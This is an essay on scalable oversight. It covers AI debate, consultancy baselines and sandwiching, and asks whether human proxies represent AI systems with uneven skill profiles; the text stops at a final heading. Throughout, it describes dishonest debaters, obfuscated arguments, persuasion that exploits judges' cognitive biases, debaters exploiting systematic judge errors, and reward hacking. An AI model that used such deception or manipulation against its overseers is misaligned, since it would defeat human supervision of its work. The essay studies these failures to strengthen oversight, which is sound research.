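# Uneven AI capabilities and the use of human experts and non-experts as stand-ins in AI oversight experiments

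## Debate, sandwiching and the use of people in place of AI systems

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In debate, the best-known method, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Sandwiching is a way to test such methods on a task where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model, and the experts check the outcome. Research on both debate and sandwiching often uses human proxy studies, in which people stand in either for an AI system that does not exist yet or for the people who will one day have to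 supervise it.

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this produces a model that merely sounds truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. Scalable oversight is about the remaining tasks, where even an explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. A method for these tasks has to stay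 reliable, in the words of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), "even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation it assesses".

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such a protocol in production. The case for these methods therefore rests on theory and experiments, and the strength of the experimental evidence depends heavily on who took part and whom they represented.

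### Debate and consultancy

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The scheme depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

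In one of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For a number of *n* binary digits, the range holds about 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidates, but the halving takes only about *n* steps, and the judge only has to add and subtract before the final test.

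The general result comes from complexity theory, which classes problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one system supplies a solution *x* for *H* to check, *H* can settle problems of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another quantifier and raises the class by one level. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, *H* can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

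The theorem gives a weak judge a great deal of power, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that no computational system, however "superhuman", is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Unlike people, the theorem's judge, *H*, never misreads a statement and has no favourite answer. Irving and colleagues list belief bias (judging an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion) among their reasons to worry.

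To test debate with people, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and a judge who does not know them. Few systems in 2018 were better than people at interesting tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters material that the judge cannot see. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The experimenter creates a difference in ability, called an information gap, by hiding material from the judge.

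In Michael and colleagues' experiment, two debaters argue over a question about a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which they can read and the judge cannot. One debater, chosen at random, defends the correct answer and the other defends a plausible wrong one. On each turn a debater writes up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation from the story. The software marks quotations as genuine, so they are the only thing the judge can accept without trusting a debater. The judge replies, gives a probability for each answer, and either ends the debate or continues for another round.

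The judge's score is log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at 80% on the right answer after asking for two more rounds scores −0.42, while one who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Each debater scores log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the judge puts on that debater's own answer, true or false. The judge's formula rewards honest probabilities and penalizes extra rounds, which matters because an endless debate could reveal the whole story.

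Debate experiments usually compare judges' accuracy against a baseline called consultancy. In consultancy, the judge hears from one expert, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. The length limits are doubled so that the judge gets as much text per round as in debate. Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person hears from a single source and cannot trust it. A real model under RLHF may well be right more than half of the time, but the even split makes the two conditions comparable. Debate succeeds if judges find the truth more often than they do under consultancy, and succeeds fully if their answers come close to those of someone who has read the story.

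### People in the debaters' seats

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed testing debate with people in all three roles, as the two debaters and the judge, because debate in natural language was well beyond the AI systems of the day. The uncertain part of the scheme was the human judge, which researchers could study immediately, and they could apply the lessons later, when machines were able to replace the human debaters. For a realistic version, Irving and Askell suggested two experts in a field such as physics, one telling the truth and the other lying, with a layperson as judge. The experiment tests whether the winning strategy is the honest one. This is a stricter test than whether honest debaters happen to win, because practised liars might do better than beginners.

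The reason given in 2019 mostly no longer applies, because models now debate in fluent prose. It still applied somewhat in 2023, when Michael and colleagues described their human debaters as a proxy for "future, powerful AI systems" and thought that GPT-4 might still be worse than people at deception and argument.

Irving and Askell were frank about where the substitution could mislead. Human liars give themselves away through tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to invent a consistent story. In a game where two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, the judge can ask each of them to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, and the liar will struggle. A machine might not. Experts outside law, politics and philosophy may also have had no practice at building a misleading account that hangs together, so that, as the authors put it, "they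 may be experts only in trying to tell the truth". Irving and colleagues had already noted that people may be inclined to honesty in ways that machine-learning agents are not, which is why the experimenter has to assign the lie. (Michael and colleagues later withheld both speeches until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer.)

These reservations are mostly reasons to think that an experiment could make debate look safer than it is. A human expert may be too honest, or too poor a liar, to pressure the judge as much as a capable AI system could. Irving and Askell's main worry is that experiments would lead people to believe a scheme works when it does not. They also concede that debate among three people "will not be a perfect match" for debate between two AI systems judged by a person, and that applying results from one to the other is "a hard ask".

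### Sandwiching

Sandwiching keeps the real model and puts people on either side of it. The design goes back to a proposal that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues set it out in detail. It has three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires.
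- The model has most of what the task requires, but does not reliably use it as people would wish.
- The experts can do the task and can tell whether somebody else has done it.

The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by questioning it, training it further, or using a method such as debate. They are not allowed to consult the experts or anything the experts have written. When they believe they have succeeded, the experts compare the model's behaviour with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. The researchers want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks, with nobody to correct them.

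Bowman and colleagues take the example of medical advice from Cotra. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician has read, along with outdated studies, debunked studies and many uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people without medical training can get only the sound advice out of the model, without help from clinicians or textbooks. Clinicians would review the result afterwards. In a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, lead author on the 2023 debate experiment, called sandwiching the dominant paradigm for measuring progress. He reasoned that researchers can check whether a method lifts non-experts to the level of experts, but cannot yet check whether it lifts people above the best human level.

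Irving and Askell needed people because the models were too weak to debate, whereas Cotra's approach relied on models having become strong enough to surpass some people but not those who could still mark the answers, so she needed both groups. Bowman and colleagues caution that current systems "differ in many important ways" from the future systems that oversight is meant for, and they expect sandwiching to give experience with many, but not all, of the coming difficulties.

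### Who stands in for whom

Three pairings of overseer and overseen run through the experiments.

| Pairing | The stronger party, and what it represents | The overseer, and what it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | Human experts, for future AI systems | Lay or uninformed judges, for future human supervisors | Michael and colleagues |
| Person with model | A present-day model, for a more capable future one | Non-experts, for future human supervisors | Bowman and colleagues |
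| Weaker model with stronger model | The stronger model, for a future AI system | The weaker model, for human supervisors | The digit game described below |

The experts in a sandwiching study are not in the table because they do not stand in for anyone. They provide the correct answers used to check the results, and the supervisors of a superhuman system would not have such answers.

Experiments have used a model as the judge since debate was first proposed. Irving and colleagues had two search programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a small image classifier that saw only the few pixels they revealed. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and the honest side won on 88.9% of the images when the six were picked in debate. Later work uses language models in all the roles. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative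 Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, allow the judge to be "either a human or a trusted model", and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to a "human (or otherwise weak) evaluator". Using a model instead of a person is convenient because models are cheap and don't get tired, but it assumes that a weak model is weak in the same way as a person.

People who play supervisors are much closer to what they represent than people who play AI systems are. On most plans the future supervisors will also be people, with the same memory, patience and biases. Irving and Askell argue for starting early on this ground: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." But future supervisors may have been trained or selected, and they may fail for reasons other than missing information. Jiang and colleagues call an information gap a poor proxy for a capability gap, because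 even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated for the judge to reason through. Still, a judge who has not read the story is human, as future supervisors will be, whereas a university debater playing a future AI system has no such shared nature with it. The experimenter has to hope that the skills that matter in a debate come in the same combination in both.

Suppose a physicist debates orbital mechanics before a lay judge. She knows more physics than he does, and most of us would also expect her to spot a wrong step in a derivation that he would miss, and to explain the error better than another layperson could. These are three different abilities, but an experimenter who recruits her for her knowledge more or less gets the other two as well. A language model may not have the same combination. It could answer the question correctly but miss the faulty step in its opponent's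 argument, or find the faulty step but fail to make the judge understand it. If debate works with physicists because they are ahead of the judge in all three abilities, the result need not carry over to a model that is far ahead in one and level with the judge in another.

Even in people, knowledge of a subject does not always come with the ability to notice a listener's misunderstanding. In one of the informal debates that Irving and Askell report, on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson present believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert knew the subject well but did not notice the misunderstanding, and so never corrected an easy mistake. The organisers changed the rules for the next debate so that the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater.

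## What the assumption of a single capability gap says, and how it can fail

Researchers who call one party "more capable" than another have usually measured one difference and assume it covers several others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debate before two kinds of judge: people without expertise in the subject, and other language models. Benchmark leaderboards consistently placed Opus 4.5 above the model judges. Carro and colleagues admit that this is a limited measure of the gap, but they see an advantage in it because it captures "a broader notion of capability" that includes persuasion. That may be right, but inferring skill at persuading a judge from benchmark scores is safe only if the two go together. The leaderboards also rank only models, so the assumed gap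 between Opus 4.5 and the human judges is based on the humans' lack of expertise. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) put the whole gap between overseer and overseen on one scale, the Elo rating system used to rank chess players.

### Six skills

A party to a debate or a sandwiching study may need any of these:

- Solving the task: reaching the right answer alone.
- Judging a given answer: telling whether someone else's answer is right.
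- Finding the flaw: saying where a wrong answer goes wrong.
- Persuading: getting a listener to accept a conclusion.
- Resisting persuasion: holding out against a good speech for a bad conclusion.
- Knowing what one does not know: being confident only as often as one is right.

Even adjacent abilities on this list can differ within one person or model. A reader may know that a proof is wrong because its conclusion is absurd, and still not find the faulty line. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the models used as debaters solved 60% to 74% of their problems alone, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they only had to judge a given answer.

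The capability gap on skill *i* is *a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*, where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the overseen party's score and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the overseer's. A gap is uniform if it has the same sign on every skill the experiment depends on, even if its size varies. Two parties have crossing profiles if each beats the other on some skills, or on some items within one skill. For example, a doctor and a model that each diagnose 80 out of 100 patients correctly, but misdiagnose different patients, have crossing profiles even though their scores are equal.

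The assumption of a single capability gap is that the gap is uniform across skills, so whoever is better at one skill (usually solving the task) is also better at the others. Persuasion differs because it depends on both the debater's skill at persuading and the judge's skill at resisting persuasion. A debater can persuade a judge without being better than the judge at anything else.

### What the two protocols demand

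| Skill | Who needs it in debate | Who needs it in sandwiching |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | The debaters, beyond the judge's level | The model, beyond the non-experts' level |
| Judging a given answer | The judge, on the narrow point where the debate ends | The experts, on every item; the non-experts, with help |
| Finding the flaw | Whichever debater faces a false claim | The non-experts, or a critic that assists them |
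| Persuading | The honest debater, about as well as the dishonest one | Nobody; a persuasive model is a hazard |
| Resisting persuasion | The judge | The non-experts |
| Knowing what one does not know | The debaters, and a judge who decides when to stop | The non-experts, who decide when they have succeeded |

In the theory of debate, capability is a single quantity, the amount of computation a party can do. A machine with more computing time can do anything a machine with less can do. A debater with unlimited computation can solve the task, spot every false step in the opponent's case, and predict how the judge will react to any statement, since the judge is a fixed procedure. This definition makes the gap uniform, so the theorems do not cover a debate in which the debater is ahead of the judge in some respects and behind in others.

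In theory, the judge has to do very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a yes-or-no question that a circuit of elementary logic gates can answer, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits for a circuit of *s* gates, and then three more bits for the output Alice claimed and the two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. The judge has to read them correctly and know what one gate does. Bob has the harder job of finding the one bad gate among a million.

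People judge in words, which is harder. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and has to rule on a single inference in a proof about "functors" and "adjoints". Such a judge could in principle see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements full of terms they do not understand. They infer from the theory that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the strength of the debaters, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold. They also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule, partly because a judge cannot always determine whether a debater has lied.

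The two debaters also have to be roughly equal. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is too strong, she may lie in ways that Bob cannot refute, and they suggest running the same model on both sides. Later theory relaxes this condition. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited computing time must still win, with high probability, against an opponent with unlimited time. This requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form a person could check. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) measures the advantage as the ratio between the number of moves open to the side that ought to win and the number open to the other side. The best general guarantee on the judge's error shrinks only as one over that ratio when neither debater can see the other's options, and much faster when both can. Having both debaters far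 ahead of the judge doesn't help in either case.

A false argument can also contain a flaw that neither debater can find. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into steps so hard that the honest debater cannot find the false one, even though both may know it exists. This problem came up in debates among people, which shows that human stand-ins can expose a weakness in a protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way round it. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she cannot do this reliably, and Bob wins. An honest Bob needs not much more computation than Alice. An honest Alice can win only if she finds an argument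 that still holds when the probabilities shift slightly, a condition called stability. (An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the main theorem.) The new protocol requires Bob to know how uncertain he should be about each subclaim, which is a different skill from finding the flaw.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of conditions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Buhl and colleagues assume that training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy, and that Bob needs at most polynomially more computation than Alice. The judge may make mistakes, and random ones should average out over training. But the debaters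 would learn to exploit systematic mistakes, so the safety case needs a bound on those. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low that bound must be. People cannot judge every debate, so a model simulates their judgements, and its errors need a similar bound.

Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about the judges. Trials with human debaters could provide some of this evidence, but only about the biases that human debaters think of exploiting. A post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes letting debaters block questions on which they expect the judges to be biased. That would help, but debaters would also need to know the judges' weaknesses and be willing to report them.

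### How far a lead in one skill predicts a lead in another

The following calculation is only an illustration and not a finding from the literature. Suppose two skills follow normal distributions in a population, and express scores as standard deviations from the mean. Let *X* be the score on the first skill, *Y* the score on the second, and *r* the correlation between them. Then

*Y* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²) · *E*,

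where *E* is whatever affects the second skill independently of the first, itself normal with standard deviation 1. Take two members of the population, A and B, and suppose A leads by *d* on the first skill. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives

*Y*<sub>A</sub> − *Y*<sub>B</sub> = *rd* + √(1 − *r*²) · (*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>B</sub>).

On average, then, A's lead shrinks from *d* to *rd*. The difference between two independent values of *E* has a standard deviation of √2, so the lead on the second skill varies around that average with standard deviation √(2(1 − *r*²)). The probability that A leads on the second skill too is

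Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution lying below *z* standard deviations above its mean.

| A's lead on the first skill | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 56% | 66% | 83% |
| 2 standard deviations | 61% | 79% | 97% |
| 4 standard deviations | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a person who is two standard deviations ahead of another in solving problems is behind in the other skill about one time in five. That may be tolerable for one skill, but a uniform gap requires a lead in every skill. If five other skills each correlate at 0.5 with the first, and are related to one another only through it, the probability that the person leads in all five is 0.79 to the fifth power, or about 31%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 86%. These probabilities would be higher if the five skills had more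 in common than this assumes. Experimenters can also improve the odds by recruiting people with a very large lead, as when they compare a physicist with a layperson.

These percentages do not apply to a comparison between a person and a language model. The formula takes both its unit of measurement and its correlation from the population. It also assumes that *E* comes from the same distribution for A and B, so that neither is favoured on the second skill beyond what we would expect from the first. This is a fair assumption for two people, but a model learned its skills differently, and its *E* could lie far outside the human range in either direction.

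### Correlation across a population and the shape of one profile

Even if skills correlate perfectly across language models, a model can combine them differently from a typical person. Suppose five models of increasing strength score −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 at solving problems, and −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 at finding flaws, all in human standard deviations from the human mean. The correlation between the two skills is exactly 1, yet the fourth model is two standard deviations above the average person at solving problems and one below at finding flaws. If the correlation among people is 0.5, a person as good as that model at solving problems would be about one standard deviation above average at finding flaws.

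Researchers have measured correlations among language models' test scores, but even a very high correlation would not show that a human expert has the right mix of strengths to stand in for a model. A correlation describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so it would stay the same if every model scored three points lower on finding flaws. Skills can therefore correlate across models even when an individual model has a mix of strengths and weaknesses that is unusual in people, so the correlation and the mix need separate evidence.

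A profile that differs markedly from the human pattern is often called *jagged*. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses a bridge to show why an average describes such a profile poorly. The pylons are what the system knows, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. With one span of 2 metres and one of 8, an engineer who averages the two gets 5. But someone walking across spends 80% of the time on the long span, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A benchmark score is like the engineer's average. It may be even more misleading in a debate, because a debater who wants to win has a reason to lead the judge onto the long span and keep the argument there.

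Training could make a model's skills uneven in ways that have no close parallel in people. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to point out lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. A physicist with honest colleagues, by contrast, can still spot a bad derivation. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that some of a system's knowledge rests only on rules of thumb, learned from very many examples, that it cannot turn into arguments of a reasonable length. They mention research taste as a likely case. Such a system would be good at solving problems but bad at persuading an honest judge, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers.

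### How debates with human stand-ins can mislead

A debater can know more than the judge but be no better at finding errors. Elasky and colleagues found such cases in experiments with language models in every role. In each of five pairings, the stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or visual-logic problem and also acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and the weaker model judged. The stronger model solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, but debate led to better verdicts than consultancy in only three. In those three, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The size of the stronger model's lead in solving problems did not predict whether debate would help. Debate helped when Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge solved 65.2%, but made no difference when Qwen3.5-35B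 had a bigger lead over its judge, 65.2% to 52.0%. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judges also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings support only a hypothesis, but the pattern is what one would expect if the relevant gap is in judging answers.

Human debaters like the physicist would probably not reveal this problem, because her ability to spot errors comes with her knowledge. When the experimenter creates an information gap, having the knowledge and spotting errors are almost the same ability, because a debater who has the story can look up the sentence that refutes the opponent. Results from human debaters are therefore too optimistic about a system that knows a great deal but is bad at finding errors.

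A debater might instead know no more than the judge but be too persuasive for the judge to resist. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave both sides the same evidence and found that presentation alone moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. Human experts may be less persuasive than a capable model, so judges' accuracy in human debates may again overstate how accurate they would be when models debate.

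Human studies could err in the other direction when they measure the advantage of debate over consultancy. If persuasion harms consultancy more than it harms debate, studies with moderately persuasive humans will make that advantage look smaller than it would be with highly persuasive AI systems. Persuasion could do less harm in debate because an equally persuasive opponent can defend the truth, while a consultant speaks unopposed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters on the verdicts of a model judge and included a deliberately weakened judge, which the second speaker swayed easily. When the first speaker could reply, the weakened judge did almost as well as the standard judge had done without that extra turn.

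Human results are also too pessimistic when the judge is better than the real system at part of the task. For example, a model might handle the algebra of a mechanics problem correctly but misjudge which way a door will swing, and a human judge could catch that error without help from either debater. Judges have almost no chance to contribute in this way in experiments that hide the source text, and a lay judge facing a physicist has few chances. Debate with a jagged system might therefore work better than the experiments suggest, but only if judges know where they are stronger than the system, and they may not. Irving and colleagues describe a judge choosing a holiday, who thinks Bali is obviously better than Alaska until a debater mentions that the passport will not arrive in time. A judge who trusts a first impression will sometimes overrule a debater who is right.

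A blind spot that both debaters share is harder to detect than any of these, because the debaters won't disagree about it. Running one model on both sides makes the debaters equally strong, but it also gives them the same gaps in knowledge. Even different models may not differ enough. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of language models as judges of right and wrong answers, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover but would not expose a mistake that both debaters believe. Prover-estimator debate does not obviously help either, since Bob's defence is to give low probabilities, and he will not give one to a false step he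 doesn't doubt.

Two human experts share the errors of their field, but their training differs, so one may notice what the other misses. When the experimenters assign sides, one expert also always argues for the truth, whereas in the game Irving and colleagues designed, both debaters may give the same wrong answer. Both differences make the results of human experiments too hopeful, and the second does the same in experiments that assign sides to models.

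### When the expert's check is wrong

Sandwiching assumes that the experts are more reliable than the model on every item they mark. Even if they are more reliable on average, the model can be right about particular items where the experts are wrong. Suppose a non-expert questions a model carefully and accepts a correct answer that the experts' key marks as false. The study counts this as a failure of oversight even though the method worked, so it underestimates the method on such items.

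The experiment's result is too hopeful when the non-experts share the experts' misconception and push the model into it. The model then abandons a correct answer, and the answer key counts this as a success. When experimenters compare two methods, both kinds of error favour the method that pulls the model towards accepted opinion over the one that best draws out what the model knows. Adding non-experts would not help, because the error is in the key. Looking only at the items on which the model and the experts disagree would help if someone could settle who is right, but that requires a more reliable check than the judgement of the experts who wrote the key. The problem also grows as models improve, because there are fewer items on which the model is wrong and the experts are right, while the mistakes in the key remain.

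### Matching only the skills that the protocol uses

Defenders of human proxy studies can reasonably answer many of these objections by saying that a stand-in has to match the AI system only on the skills that the protocol uses. If a model is bad at chess and a human debater plays well, the difference doesn't matter in a debate about a science-fiction story. Good design can also keep the number of relevant skills small. For instance, when quotations are verified, the judge doesn't have to detect invented evidence. In the circuit game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, eloquence is useless because Bob can only name a gate.

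The reply works best for games as tightly constrained as that one. When debaters can speak freely, the rules do not determine which skills matter. A debater rewarded for winning will use whatever moves the judge, so debates between machines may depend on a skill that played no part in the human experiment, such as an instinct for phrasing that the judge finds authoritative. Human debaters could not have shown the effect of that skill if they lacked it.

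The relevant capability gap can be measured for a given protocol and model. Elasky and colleagues propose an audit before anyone relies on debate, which tests whether the critic judges answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Both tests compare the parties on a skill that the protocol uses, so they don't assume that a lead in solving problems carries over to that skill. But comparing the critic with the judge requires questions with known answers, and scalable oversight is meant for tasks without them. To use the audit for those tasks, a developer would have to assume that the critic's lead on questions people can mark carries over to questions they can't.

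## How far skills go together in people

People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it is the main reason to expect that someone who is ahead in one skill will also be ahead in another. But the tests used cover vocabulary, memory, spatial reasoning and speed, and don't usually measure whether someone notices that a layperson has misunderstood a question.

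### The positive manifold and the general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, summarise earlier research on people, which found an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between cognitive tests. They also report that the general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores, usually explains 40 to 50% of all the variation in test performance.

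These two figures are nearly the same fact. Suppose *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*. The weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, known as the first principal component, then accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

For ten tests that correlate at 0.45, the general factor accounts for just over 50% of the variation in scores, and this share falls towards 45% with more tests. The general factor therefore summarises the correlations without showing what causes them. It also leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so most people are noticeably better at some things than at others.

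The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, analysed 97 samples with 52,340 people in total. The first round of analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples, and in 23 of the other 26, a second round reduced several factors to one. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variation on average, with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points between samples. However, finding a general factor in every dataset does not prove it is the same factor each time, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

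At correlations of this size, someone who scores much higher than another person on one test will probably score higher on a second test too, but the first result is a poor predictor of whether they will score higher on every one of five other tests.

### Whether the correlations weaken among the most able

Experts tend to come from the upper end of the range, where the correlations may be lower. Charles Spearman suggested in 1927 that tests correlate less among people of high ability, which is now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a test of this idea on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning and compared their results on seven other tests. The first component explained 43.6% of the variation among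 the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If the seven tests were all equally correlated, these shares would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. A child who led another by two standard deviations on one test would then also lead on a second test 70% of the time among the low scorers and 65% among the high scorers.

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies spanning a hundred years and found the same tendency, but it may not be very robust. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* points out that only a little more than half of the pooled studies confirmed the law directly. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at the ages of 7, 9 and 10. The difference was in the predicted direction at each age but was mostly not significant. Illness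 or low motivation could also explain at least part of the tendency. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that such disturbances can produce it. A child with a fever does badly on every test, so low scores correlate across tests for a reason unrelated to the structure of ability.

The weaker correlation between skills among able people matters less in an experiment that compares an expert with a layperson, because the comparison spans the whole range of ability and the correlation in the whole population applies. It matters more when the experimenter has to choose among able people. If the debaters and judges all come from the same university, for example, they may hardly differ in general ability, and the debaters' advantage will come mostly from material the judges cannot see.

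### What practice in one field does for other skills

Experimenters usually recruit experts by field, though, not by ability test scores. A physicist has spent years practising physics, so it matters whether practice in one skill improves others. Psychologists call such improvement *near transfer* when the skills are closely related (algebra helping with geometry) and *far transfer* when they are loosely related (algebra helping with Chinese).

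Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that chess players are half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. This could mean that chess makes people cleverer, or that clever people take up chess and stay with it. To find out, Sala and Gobet combined experiments in which children received instruction in chess or music, or exercises for working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). The effects looked promising when the comparison group did nothing special. They almost vanished when that group had some other new activity to be excited about, which rules out a placebo effect. For music and working memory, there were enough studies to separate the two comparisons:

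| Training and what it was meant to improve | Compared with children who did nothing special | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music, on other cognitive and academic skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on other cognitive and academic skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The numbers are gains in standard deviations. The gain persists only in the last row, which is the only row for near transfer. Only one chess study had an active comparison group, and it found a gain of 0.10.

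In a later analysis, *Cognitive Training* (2022), Gobet and Sala covered adults as well as children, and video games as well as chess and music. They included 332 samples with 21,968 participants. Average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, but fell to 0.00 after they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Many researchers in the field object that every training programme is different, so an overall average hides the ones that work. Gobet and Sala answer that the results varied no more than would be expected by chance.

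The programmes in these experiments were short compared with a professional education, so ten years of physics might still improve a person's general reasoning. Still, the results favour the view that clever people choose demanding fields. If so, an expert's advantage outside the field is about as large as selection alone would produce. For chess players this is half a standard deviation, which would put a random player ahead of a random non-player about 64% of the time. Inside the field, the advantage can be very large. Chess experts know tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, which are of little use for anything else.

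An old theory by Thorndike and Woodworth holds that skills transfer to the extent that they have elements in common. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* also uses this theory to explain such results. Solving a physics problem, judging somebody else's solution and finding the error in it all draw on the same knowledge of physics, so one would expect an expert to do better than a non-expert at all three. Persuading a layperson requires that knowledge too, but also a good idea of what the layperson is thinking, which studying physics does not teach.

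### Judging answers and finding flaws

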